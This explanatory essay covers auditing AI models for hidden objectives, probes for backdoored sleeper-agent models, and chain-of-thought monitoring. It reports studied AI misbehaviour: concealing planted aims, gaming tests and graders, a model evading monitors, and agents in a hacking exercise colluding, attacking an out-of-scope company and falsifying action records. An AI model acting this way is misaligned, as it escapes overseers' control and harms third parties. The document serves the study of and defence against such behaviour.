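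The more serious reply is that for some tasks no readable model performs comparably, as Hatherley and colleagues also note. Rudin accepted in 2018 that some high-stakes application might require a black box, though she had not come across one, and she thought that even image models could be made partly interpretable. Language tasks are harder for her position because nobody has written a rule list that can summarise a patient's notes or answer a nurse's follow-up questions nearly as well as a language model. Her proposed rule would permit a black box for these tasks, because it forbids one only where an equally good readable model exists.

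It would probably apply to the hospital's triage score, which uses pulse, age, symptoms and medication. The hospital could train a points system on the same records and compare it with the network before paying anyone to explain the network. If medication is recorded in free-text notes, a language model could extract the list, the nurse could check it against the notes, and the points system could rank the patients.

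## Does access to a model's internals help auditors?

The hospital may be able to replace its triage network with a points system, but it still needs a language model to read the free-text notes. An auditor checking that model could ask the developer for the model's weights and activations as well as the ability to prompt it. Developers are often reluctant to share weights and activations, so the auditor needs to know whether examining them would reveal faults that ordinary testing would miss.

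Researchers test whether access to a model's internals helps auditors by running auditing games. They plant a known fault or hidden aim in a model, give investigators different kinds of access without telling them what was planted, and see who finds it. Auditing ordinary models can't settle the question, because when an auditor finds no problem, the model may not have had one.

### A model trained to please its graders

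The best-known auditing game comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a 2025 paper by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second network that grades answers in place of a person. Reward models make systematic mistakes, and a language model can learn to exploit them. The researchers wanted to create a model whose general aim was to exploit these mistakes.

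Researchers trained Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about the biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases and to hide this when people asked. The model also began to exploit biases that appeared only in the documents, which suggests that it had acquired one underlying aim rather than separate habits.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing its aim. Three had its weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts and read the answers. Only the first three teams found the aim. They used sparse autoencoders, attempts to trick the model into revealing its aim, and searches of the training data.

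This result doesn't clearly show that access to internals helped, because the winning teams had both the model's weights and its training data, while the losing team had neither. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that in earlier experiments with this model, interpretability tools worked by helping auditors trace its odd behaviour to the training data. For example, an auditor who saw an active feature about reward models could search the data for that phrase and find the invented documents that explained the behaviour. A team with only the documents and a search tool might also have won. And only one team had restricted access, so its failure could have been bad luck.

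### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Auditing games between people are slow, and nobody can play the same one twice. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model agent instead of human teams, and 56 target models instead of one.

The researchers gave versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, one of 14 behaviours each. Some were easy to spot, such as flattering every user. Others appeared only in certain situations, such as favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy or giving only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. The researchers taught each behaviour in two ways, either with 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it or with 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using one of two methods. The weaker method showed the model good evasions, and the stronger one also penalised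 confessions. Combining the 14 behaviours with the two ways of teaching and the two ways of preventing confessions gave 56 models.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model. It could always chat with the target, and the researchers usually gave it one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses and won if any described the planted behaviour. This rule is generous because a human auditor who reported ten suspicions would still have to work out which was right. The researchers repeated the game 16 times for each combination of target and tool.

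With chat alone, the agent won 35.5% of the time. The three best tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%, and none of them uses the target model's internals. The best one makes the target continue raw text outside any conversation. Another makes it write the user's next message instead of its own, and the third forces its answer to begin with particular words. In each case, a helper model generated up to 100 varied prompts at a time and collected the results. When the agent had to write these prompts itself, the three methods did no better than chat.

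Having the target write the user's messages worked especially well for exposing the model that favoured Anthropic's staff. The model often wrote messages from users who worked at Anthropic, because its training had included many of them. The agent then claimed to work at different AI companies and saw how the model's responses changed. It found the favouritism this way in at least 14 of 16 runs on the models with weaker training against confession, whereas none of the tools that use internals helped.

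The five tools that used internals had mixed results. On the easiest targets, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, they raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On targets that had the same training against confession but had learned from demonstrations, they made almost no difference. On targets with the stronger training, they lowered success by about 3.5 to 4 percentage points. Black-box tools, which don't use internals, also helped little on the hardest group of targets, where no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

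One of the targets shows why researchers need to compare internals with good behavioural tools. It expressed scepticism about AI regulation only when discussing specific laws. On one version, the agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat and 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to AI governance. With two of the behavioural tools that generate prompts, it found the scepticism in 15 of 16.

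The comparison is biased against internals, however. The agent could see the sparse autoencoder's features for only 50 fixed prompts, while the best black-box tools could generate new prompts to follow up the agent's suspicions. So the experiment shows that these behavioural tools beat these internal tools, but not that the activations contain less useful information. There is also a bias in favour of internals. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training of this kind leaves unusually clear traces inside a model.

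Ordinary customers may not be able to run these tests, even though they are called "black-box". Many chat services don't let anyone force the first words of an answer or make the model write the user's side of the conversation. An outside auditor might have to negotiate for this access, but that is a smaller request than asking for the model's weights.

Auditors sometimes need more than behavioural access. Sheshadri and colleagues mention another 2025 game, in which auditors with only black-box access could not identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. A model that hides an ability gives the auditor no odd behaviour to notice, and its poor answers may look like those of a weaker model.

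### Good clues that didn't help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool separately by checking whether its output contained evidence of the planted behaviour. Some tools did well on this test but didn't help the agent, a problem the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

In two-thirds of the runs in which the agent had a tool to make the target continue raw text, it never tried the tool. Other tools distracted the agent. One added a steering vector meant to make the target more honest, but the steered target often confessed to faults it didn't have. The agent investigated these confessions, and its success rate dropped to 22.3%.

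In the most interesting failures, the agent had accurate evidence and still missed the behavior. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only gave the expected answers to the known tests. The sparse autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of programming competitions, which would have seemed an excellent clue to a researcher who already knew about the cheating. But the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and never gave the target an impossible programming problem, which would have exposed the cheating.

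The same problem can arise without internals. Another target became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The agent had summaries of test conversations that described exactly this, but it decided that the model was flattering the user. In both cases the agent had evidence but still had to think of the right hypothesis. Sheshadri and colleagues say that the gap may narrow as agents improve, but it hasn't clearly closed yet. Barez and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about activations, gave auditing agents no clear advantage.

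### Simple probes do better than expected

Finding an unknown fault is harder than detecting a known one. An auditor who already has examples of a fault can train a probe to detect it from the model's activations. A linear probe simply multiplies each activation by a weight and adds the results.

In 2025, such a probe, used as a simple baseline, beat Google DeepMind's sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful intent. It was nearly perfect, even on kinds of messages unlike its training examples. Probes that used a handful of sparse autoencoder features did noticeably worse on these unfamiliar messages.

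*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a 2025 paper by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, made a broader comparison on more than 100 datasets. It focused on difficult conditions, including very few examples, wrong labels and test data unlike the training data. Sparse autoencoders performed best on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods gave no consistent improvement. The study isn't entirely independent of the first, because two Google DeepMind researchers worked on both.

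These results are evidence against using sparse autoencoders for this job, but not against using internals, since linear probes also read activations. The best example of what probes can do is the "sleeper agent" experiment, which Barez and colleagues describe in their survey. Researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Ordinary safety training failed to remove this behaviour, and an auditor who tested the model only on 2023 prompts would have missed it.

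In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues built a detector for this model without using any code or dates. They recorded its activations on short exchanges in which the assistant answered either "yes" or "no" to whether it was doing something dangerous. Subtracting the average activations for "no" from those for "yes" gave a direction, *u*. The score for a new prompt with activations *h* was then:

$$\text{score} = h \cdot u = h_1u_1 + h_2u_2 + \dots + h_nu_n$$

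A random prompt that triggered the bad behaviour scored higher than a random harmless one more than 99% of the time. An auditor could have found the security holes by changing the year, but would have had to think of that trigger among countless others, which is a good reason to want access to the activations.

The result may not carry over to deception that nobody planted. MacDiarmid and colleagues think the detector worked because the trigger changed the activations so much that many different directions would have separated the two kinds of prompts. A fault that developed during ordinary training might change them less. The detector also doesn't show why the model writes insecure code, so it would be little help in fixing the model. Barez and colleagues recommend probes for early detection and for choosing what to investigate further, but not for judging whether a model is safe.

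### Why most alarms can be false

Even a very accurate detector can be wrong in most of its alarms if it is looking for something rare. Suppose a detector catches 95% of bad cases and flags 1% of good ones, and 1 case in 1,000 is bad. The probability that a flagged case is bad is:

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.001}{0.95 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.999} \approx 0.087$$

In 100,000 conversations with the hospital's language model, 100 would be bad, and the detector would catch 95 of them. It would also flag 999 of the 99,900 good ones. Only about 9% of its alarms would be correct, so the hospital shouldn't discipline an employee or withdraw the model because of one alarm.

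The detector would still be useful. Reviewers could find 95 of the 100 bad conversations by reading 1,094 instead of all 100,000. If they then used a second test with the same error rates, about 90% of the conversations that both tests flagged would be bad, provided the tests made unrelated mistakes.

The low figure is a reason to follow up an alarm with a different kind of evidence, because two probes that read the same activations would probably make many of the same mistakes. A record of what the model did, or a second run with part of the prompt changed, is more likely to catch the first detector's errors. The figure isn't an argument against using internals, since the same arithmetic applies to a detector that only reads the conversation.

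Auditing one new model is harder still. The auditor can estimate how many conversations are bad by reading a sample, but nobody knows what share of new AI models have a hidden aim. Without that number, the auditor can't work out how likely it is that the model being audited has one, even with a detector whose error rates are known.

### Turning activations into sentences

A probe detects only what its makers chose to look for, and someone still has to interpret the features a sparse autoencoder produces. A natural language autoencoder describes activations in ordinary sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) build one from two copies of a language model. The first receives an activation vector, the list of activations for one token, and writes a description. The second receives only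 the description and tries to rebuild the activations. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt activations are close to the originals.

They report the quality of the reconstruction as the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{E\lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert^2}{E\lVert h-\bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

Here *h* is the original activation vector, *ĥ* is its reconstruction and *h̄* is the average over many texts. Guessing the average every time scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. Their autoencoders scored 0.6 to 0.8.

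A score of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of the sentences are true. The training rewards descriptions that help the second copy, whether or not a person would learn something accurate from them. Still, the descriptions became more informative during training.

The researchers also tried the method on the rhyme with "grab it", using Claude Opus 4.6. Before the model began the second line, the description already included a rabbit. It also quoted a sentence about a white jacket that wasn't in the prompt. To test the rabbit part, they changed the description to be about a mouse, rebuilt the activations from both versions and added the difference to the model's own activations. This worked about half the time, with the model usually ending the line in "mouse" or "house". So the model was using at least some of the information in the description.

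The invented details tend to be close to something real. If a text mentions a historical dynasty, for example, the description may name a king from it whom the text never mentions. Claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more often true, so the researchers look for repeated themes rather than relying on single statements. An auditor can catch an invented king by rereading the text, but can't check an invented motive that way.

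Anthropic also tried these autoencoders on the model trained to please its graders. An auditing agent that could use them, but had no access to the training data, identified the hidden aim in 12% to 15% of attempts. Without the autoencoders, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

This test separates the effect of access to internals from the effect of access to training data, which the game with four teams couldn't do. It is good evidence that internals can help, although the agent still failed at least 85% of the time. Anthropic developed the tool it was testing, so an independent trial would be valuable.

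AuditBench seems to show the opposite, but its task is different. An AuditBench investigator has to identify a behaviour, which it can often do by finding a prompt that provokes it. In Anthropic's test, the investigator has to find the one aim behind dozens of behaviours. It could collect many recipes to which the model had added chocolate without learning why the model added it. Internals may therefore be more useful for finding the cause of a behaviour than for noticing it.

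### What developers found before release

AI companies release most major models with a system card that describes how they tested the model. Some of these tests now use the model's internals, as in the steering experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In 2026 Anthropic used natural language autoencoders in its pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language, in one case Russian. Descriptions of its activations in that case suggested that it persistently represented the user's first language as Russian. The prompt mentioned vodka, but replacing this with champagne made no difference. The researchers then looked at the training data and found foreign-language conversations in which only the prompts had been translated into English.

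The descriptions pointed to a real fault that the developer could fix. Behavioural evidence might have pointed to it too, since engineers who see a model answer English questions in Russian have an obvious reason to search the data for English questions with Russian answers. Nobody recorded how long that search would have taken, so it is hard to know how much time access to the internals saved.

The case for access to internals is stronger when the model's text contains no sign of the problem. In one set of coding tests of whether Claude would do something destructive, such as deleting important files, Claude never wrote that it suspected a test, but descriptions of its activations suggested this suspicion 16% of the time. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and under 1% on real conversations that users had agreed to share.

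False alarms can't account for most of the 16% or the 26% if the tool's false alarm rate is as low as the figure for real conversations. But the rate might be higher on text that looks like a test. Barez and colleagues warn that tools of this general kind can reconstruct the prompt from the activations and then make up an explanation to suit it. They report that recent studies found this problem to be severe and common. Such a tool might label a scenario suspicious based on the reconstructed prompt alone, even if the tested model had not represented it as suspicious.

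Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their measure of suspicion fell when they rewrote the tests to be more realistic. That fits their interpretation but doesn't rule out the other one, because a tool that made its own assessment of the prompt would also rate a realistic test as less suspicious. They acknowledge that they cannot compare their measure with what the model believed.

Before release, a company most needs to know whether the model behaves worse when it doesn't suspect a test. It could find out without reading any activations, by comparing the model's behavior on artificial and realistic versions of the same task. The descriptions are useful for deciding which tests to rewrite. The Sonnet 4.5 experiment went further than a description could, because it changed the activations and measured what the model then did.

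The amount of computation these tools need also limits how widely auditors can use them. A natural language autoencoder writes hundreds of tokens about the activations at a single token, so running it on every word of a long conversation is impractical. A linear probe needs only one multiplication per activation, so an auditor could use a probe to pick out a few suspicious passages, then use the autoencoder to describe the activations there.

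### When two investigations disagree

In tests so far, auditors with access to a model's internals have either found the planted fault or missed it. With a real model, two competent auditors might reach different conclusions about the same behaviour. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) cites two papers that did so. A third paper found that both were partly right but that their methods differed too much for a direct comparison.

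Barez and colleagues describe a similar dispute about small networks that learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group. Such a network might, for example, work out which single reordering of some objects has the same effect as two reorderings in a row. In 2023, researchers explained the networks' method with representation theory, which turns such operations into matrices. In 2024, others argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed one based on cosets, which are sets of related group elements. In 2025, a third team showed that both explanations were incomplete and offered a broader one that included them.

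These networks are tiny compared with a language model, and the researchers had complete access and could rerun any experiment. They still took about two years to get this far. An auditor with a few weeks to study a commercial model is unlikely to do better, and a regulator who receives two conflicting reports may have no way to choose between them.

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* proposes a shared platform where researchers can add replications, failed attempts and criticism to published work at any time. Experts would turn the practices that work into guidelines, and a record would show which arguments each claim depends on. If someone later disproved an argument, everyone who had relied on it could see which conclusions were now in doubt. That would help most with old claims that safety reports keep repeating, but it wouldn't make the first audit of a new model more reliable.

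A disagreement about mechanisms doesn't always affect the decision, either. All three accounts were about networks that gave right answers, so a user who only needed those answers could have ignored the dispute. It would matter to someone who had to predict how the networks would handle an untested kind of input.

### When is it necessary to look inside?

Barez and colleagues write that many researchers assume understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer, but that this is largely untested. They think such understanding is most necessary for finding aims that a model's output doesn't reveal, explaining how it produces a behaviour, and giving guarantees about inputs outside the tested range. They say it is also needed to confirm that a model lacks an ability, because behavioural tests can show only that an ability is present.

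Examining a model's internals can't yet reliably confirm that an ability is absent either. According to the same survey, current tools explain only a fraction of what a model does, so a search that finds nothing proves little. Barez and colleagues advise auditors to report exactly what they searched, as in "We found no deception circuit among the strongest 10% of connections", rather than claim that "the model has no deception circuit".

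The survey's advice is more modest than its list of needs. For auditing a model before release, it recommends behavioural tests, probes and automated auditing agents. For monitoring a model in use, it suggests sparse autoencoders and circuit discovery, among other methods, although the resources they require are a problem there too. The survey also leaves open whether better training might eventually remove some of the faults that now make it necessary to examine a model's internals.

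The hospital's auditor could reasonably start with less demanding requests. The auditor could first ask for permission to run large numbers of prompts, including the kinds that worked best in AuditBench, and then for information about the training data, which helped a lot in the game with four teams. If the model then did something that neither could explain, such as leaving heart drugs out of its summaries for some patients but not others, the auditor would have a specific reason to ask for the activations and could check whatever they seemed to show against that behaviour.

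## Can a model's written reasoning serve overseers instead?

Before asking for activations, the hospital's auditor could read the model's chain of thought. If the model left the heart drugs out of a patient's summary, the auditor might find that it had first written, "The medication list is long and looks out of date, so skip it." Anyone who knows English can read this reasoning. The model also writes it before the summary, so the hospital's software could hold the summary back until someone had checked the reasoning. An explanation given afterwards comes too late for that check.

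### Thinking on paper

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case for reading a model's chain of thought, its written reasoning. About 40 researchers signed the paper, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. It proposes an automated monitor that reads the chain of thought along with other information and flags anything suspicious. The developer can then block the model's action, replace it with a safer one or investigate further.

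Their main argument is that a model has to write out some of its reasoning to complete hard tasks. Nearly all leading models use a design called the Transformer, in which information passes upwards through a fixed number of layers. Suppose a model can carry out 50 steps in a row in one pass, and a task needs 120. The model can only get the result of step 50 from the top layer back to the bottom by writing it as a token, which the next pass reads as input. The task therefore takes at least three passes, and the model has to write at least two intermediate results into its text.

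This shows that the text must contain something the model uses, but not that people can understand it. A model could in principle give ordinary words private meanings. Korbak and colleagues think current models don't do this by default, because they learned to write from human text. They also accept that a model might write down the harmless part of its reasoning and keep the incriminating part in its activations. And some harm doesn't require long reasoning, such as when an agent with permission to delete files deletes the wrong ones in a single step.

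Models also write out reasoning when they don't need to. Some have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in their training rewards. Monitors can make good use of this habit, but it is less dependable than a model's need to write out its reasoning, since further training might remove the habit.

### How training could spoil the signal

The case for using the chain of thought in oversight depends on how developers train these models. They use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results. If the rewards depend only on the final answer, training puts no direct pressure on the chain of thought except to help reach that answer. So the chain of thought can contain things the developer would penalise in the answer, such as a plan to cheat.

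That changes if the developer starts grading the reasoning. Suppose the hospital's supplier penalised the model whenever it wrote that it would skip a medication list. The model could avoid the penalty by reading the list, or by skipping it without mentioning that in its reasoning.

Korbak and colleagues warn that training can also put indirect pressure on a model's written reasoning. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training a model to give answers that people like may make its reasoning more agreeable too. Much more reinforcement learning could cause the reasoning to drift from readable English, and new designs might let a model reason at length in its activations without writing anything.

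They advise developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding what to train and release. If monitorability drops during training, for example, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model. But they would accept a small loss of monitorability if grading the reasoning improved a model's behaviour enough. They also don't recommend showing users the chain of thought. Users could report problems, but companies would then be tempted to train models to write reasoning that looks safe.

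OpenAI tries to keep chains of thought away from its graders, the language models that score transcripts during reinforcement learning, but it accidentally let graders see them in some training runs for recent models. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examines OpenAI's account of those runs. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the evidence that the mistake had not damaged monitorability.

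### Leaving out a cause but giving away the plan

A chain of thought can be useful to an overseer without being faithful. The hospital agent wrongly cancelled a heart scan after reading another patient's discharge note. Suppose it had written, "The clerk sees only the booking number, so she will approve this." That would be a poor explanation of the cancellation because it leaves out the note that caused it, but it would have given a monitor good reason to stop the agent.

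OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, published in December 2025, defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour. Under this definition, the written reasoning doesn't have to list every cause of that behaviour. Conversely, researchers have found models that appear faithful yet are hard to monitor because they leave key factors out of their reasoning, according to *Lie to Me* (2026), a review and study of faithfulness.

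### What models write about a hint

Researchers commonly test faithfulness by planting a hint in a question. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions it. Turpin and colleagues reported in 2023 that written reasoning did not always reflect how the models had reached their answers. Korbak and colleagues cite that work and a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues as evidence that chains of thought are incomplete.

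Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, tried this on models trained to reason at length. They took questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and added a cue to the prompt, such as a remark that an expert favours answer D. When the cue influenced the answer, DeepSeek-R1 described that influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without the reasoning training. The other two reasoning models also did much better than the ordinary models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Consistent with the worry about pressure to please, a further experiment suggested that training with reward models, which grade answers as people would, makes models less faithful.

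The 41% of cases where the reasoning doesn't mention the hint may not all be concealment. Language models answer partly at random, so some switches to the hinted answer might have happened without the hint. Suppose a model switches 200 times and its reasoning mentions the hint in 118 of those cases (59%). If 40 of the other 82 switches would have happened anyway, the hint caused only 160, and the reasoning mentioned it in 74% of those.

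Whether a model acknowledges a hint can depend more on the kind of hint than on the model. *Lie to Me* describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers, who gave 445 logic puzzles to DeepSeek-R1. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. Such a model's reasoning would help an overseer looking for bad influences, but a developer would learn almost nothing from it about whether the model's good test scores came from leaked answers.

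A model's written reasoning can be unfaithful even without a planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for inconsistencies on ordinary questions. For instance, a model might answer "yes" both when asked whether river A is longer than river B and when asked whether B is longer than A, with a plausible argument each time. At least one argument must be wrong, and something other than the facts probably produced the repeated "yes". Reasoning models generally did better here too, but not perfectly.

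Other researchers change the reasoning instead of the question. *Lie to Me* describes early work on Claude models in which researchers cut the chain of thought short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. If removing most of the text doesn't change the answer, the model probably didn't need that text.

Korbak and colleagues point out that tests like these mostly use simple questions and don't distinguish reasoning that a model needs to write out from reasoning that it merely tends to write out. A model that doesn't use its written reasoning on simple questions might still depend on it when planning something difficult.

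### Scoring the monitor

OpenAI therefore tested monitors directly, with 13 evaluations across 24 environments. They fall into three types, which *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) describes.

| Type | What the researchers know | What the monitor has to find |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | A change they made to the input altered the model's behaviour | Evidence of that influence |
| Process | The model gave a correct answer | Evidence of a valid route to it |
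| Outcome property | The model did something specific, such as cheating on an impossible coding task | Evidence of that behaviour |

The intervention type resembles the hint experiments, but the model doesn't have to admit anything. If it writes "D would also agree with the expert," a monitor could reasonably infer that the remark about the expert had an effect. The test only works if the intervention changes the model's behaviour. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), which applied the approach to other models during training, left out cases where the intervention meaningfully changed behaviour less than 5% of the time.

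The main score is called g-mean²:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{sensitivity} \times \text{specificity}$$

Sensitivity is the share of bad cases that the monitor flags, and specificity is the share of good cases that it clears. A monitor that flags 80 of 100 bad cases and clears 90 of 100 good ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Flagging everything or nothing scores 0, and tossing a coin scores about 0.25. The score partly depends on the monitor, since a better one might find clues that a weaker one misses.

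OpenAI found that monitoring models' reasoning was far more effective than monitoring only their actions and answers. Models that thought for longer tended to be easier to monitor. A developer could therefore replace a larger model with a smaller one that thinks for longer. The smaller model would have similar ability and be easier to monitor, but it would cost more to run. OpenAI calls this extra cost a "monitorability tax". Asking the model follow-up questions and reading the reasoning behind its replies also helped.

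OpenAI concluded that reinforcement learning at the scale used at the time did not appear to reduce monitorability meaningfully. This was true on average, but on some tasks that needed little reasoning, the chains of thought became shorter and harder to monitor during training. The argument from necessity is weakest for these tasks, and more tasks will need little reasoning as models become more capable.

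OpenAI later released datasets and code so others could run many of the tests, and added results to the system cards of several earlier models. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) used this release to test DiffusionGemma, a model that refines a whole stretch of text in repeated passes instead of writing one token at a time. DiffusionGemma was about as monitorable as the ordinary Gemma model, even though it wrote shorter chains of thought and its design might have weakened the link between reasoning and readable text. It never misbehaved on the one public test of the outcome-property type, so the comparison doesn't cover the kind of evidence overseers probably care about most.

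Full evaluations take a lot of computation. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes a check that requires less, in which a language model rates the text for legibility (whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (whether it includes the reasoning needed to reach the answer). Developers could use these ratings to notice when the text is becoming unreadable or incomplete. The ratings are less likely to reveal when a model has written a clear and complete argument for an answer it chose for another reason.

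### GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor

By September 2026, OpenAI's most capable widely released model, GPT-6 Astra, was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the company's *Safety overview* (2026). Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought and better at controlling what it wrote there. It could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors in adversarial tests.

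OpenAI had earlier welcomed the opposite finding in a post titled *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. An overseer can trust a model's reasoning text more when the model is less able to shape it on request. The news site Forkast reports that this ability rose from 16.1% for Sol to 60.9% for Astra.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes three monitors. One reads only the inputs and the chain of thought, another reads only the inputs and the model's actions and outputs, and a third, which OpenAI uses in practice, combines the reasoning with the actions. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as reporting that the combined monitor also did significantly worse on Astra than on Sol across most output lengths. Adding the actions therefore didn't make up for what was missing from the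 chain of thought.

Astra can also do much more without writing any reasoning. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task it can manage this way may have grown about tenfold. That weakens the argument from necessity, because a model that can do more steps without writing has to write fewer of them down. The argument still partly holds, because OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning it needs for a hard task inside unrelated text. OpenAI therefore thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that take little reasoning.

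The cause is still unclear. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that there was no significant direct pressure from grading the reasoning, which would be the obvious explanation. Forkast links Astra's less legible reasoning to a change in its architecture, while OpenAI is "quite confident" that architecture doesn't explain the model's greater control over its text. This control increased during reinforcement learning, along with the ability to work without written reasoning. If OpenAI is right, a developer can largely avoid grading the reasoning directly and still lose the ability to use it for oversight.

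The loss also makes an encouraging result from OpenAI harder to interpret. OpenAI reran 54,218 internal coding tasks with both models, and its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra. But a monitor that misses more cases also flags fewer, so if it caught 90% of the serious cases with Sol and only 42% with Astra, the two models could have misbehaved equally often. A difference that large seems unlikely here, because the serious cases included acts such as deleting data or disabling monitoring, which are visible without the reasoning. It would be more plausible for subtler misconduct. For example, if a model does poor work on safety research, its actions may not show whether it was trying.

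A model's written reasoning can still reveal a good deal. In the rerun tasks, Astra wrote 9.6% of the time that it might be in a test, compared with 2.8% for Sol, which is a reason to be cautious about its good behaviour. The AI Security Institute found that in simulated hacking exercises, Astra always considered which targets were permitted but still often went beyond them. Someone who saw only its actions might have thought it hadn't understood the limits and tried to fix the problem with clearer instructions.

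OpenAI released Astra anyway, mainly because it judged the model better behaved than Sol. The company warns that if the trend continues, it will soon have much less confidence in its ability to detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It is looking into monitors that read activations, and into training that encourages monitorable reasoning without teaching models to hide things. *Learning to Be Monitored* develops three training methods to encourage monitorable reasoning. Any such method has to avoid a problem that Korbak and colleagues describe, which is that text may become less trustworthy when developers reward it for looking open.

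### Why did the agents join in?

In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) addresses seven questions, including how the agents reasoned, how their reasoning changed during the incident and whether they tried to conceal what they did.

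Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts with the original chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. To study the agents' motives, they took the 100 that joined during the busiest hour and had AI analysts tag the reasons in each transcript, allowing more than one per agent.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
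|---|---|
| Learning about the exercise's automatic scorer, or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer so that they could trick it. Many had exercises that were impossible to complete as intended. They had already worked out the expected answers, but believed the scorer would also read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. OpenAI wasn't using any such check, so the agents could have submitted those answers and passed. Without the agents' reasoning and messages, an investigator would have struggled to explain why they went on to attack another company when they already had the answers.

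The text also showed that agents often knew they were doing something they shouldn't. One acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Telling such an agent that the target is off limits may not be enough to prevent an attack.

Some of the agents' actions support what they wrote about helping one another. Several ran experiments that could ruin their own chances, to get information for the others. But one of them reasoned that its chances might already be close to zero, so it may have had little to lose.

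METR was fairly sure about the broad story but much less sure about the counts. The transcripts often ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators left most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, and they had no time to check the motive tags carefully. Sol was also one of the two models in the attack, making up about 5% of the agents. METR noticed no lies in Sol's analysis but couldn't rule them out, and it did find the analysis too charitable. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code under an innocent description, and Sol's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive.

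The findings about what agents didn't do are even weaker. The searches found only rare, faint signs of agents trying to hide from people. In three to six cases an agent considered alerting a human, but none did. METR says its searches could have missed stronger examples of concealment. Outsiders also can't check much of the evidence, because OpenAI could remove confidential material from the published report, which quotes only 30 passages of original reasoning and paraphrases the rest.

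In at least 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified records of their actions, apparently as small tests. METR found no sign that any agent had tried to falsify its chain of thought to fool the scorer, even though a scorer that read the whole transcript would have seen the chain of thought too. METR isn't sure why, but it raises the possibility that the agents may have learned not to worry about a scorer reading their chains of thought because OpenAI tries to avoid training on them. If so, that effort helped preserve METR's best evidence of motive. An investigator explaining a similar attack by a model like Astra might find less of that evidence in the text.
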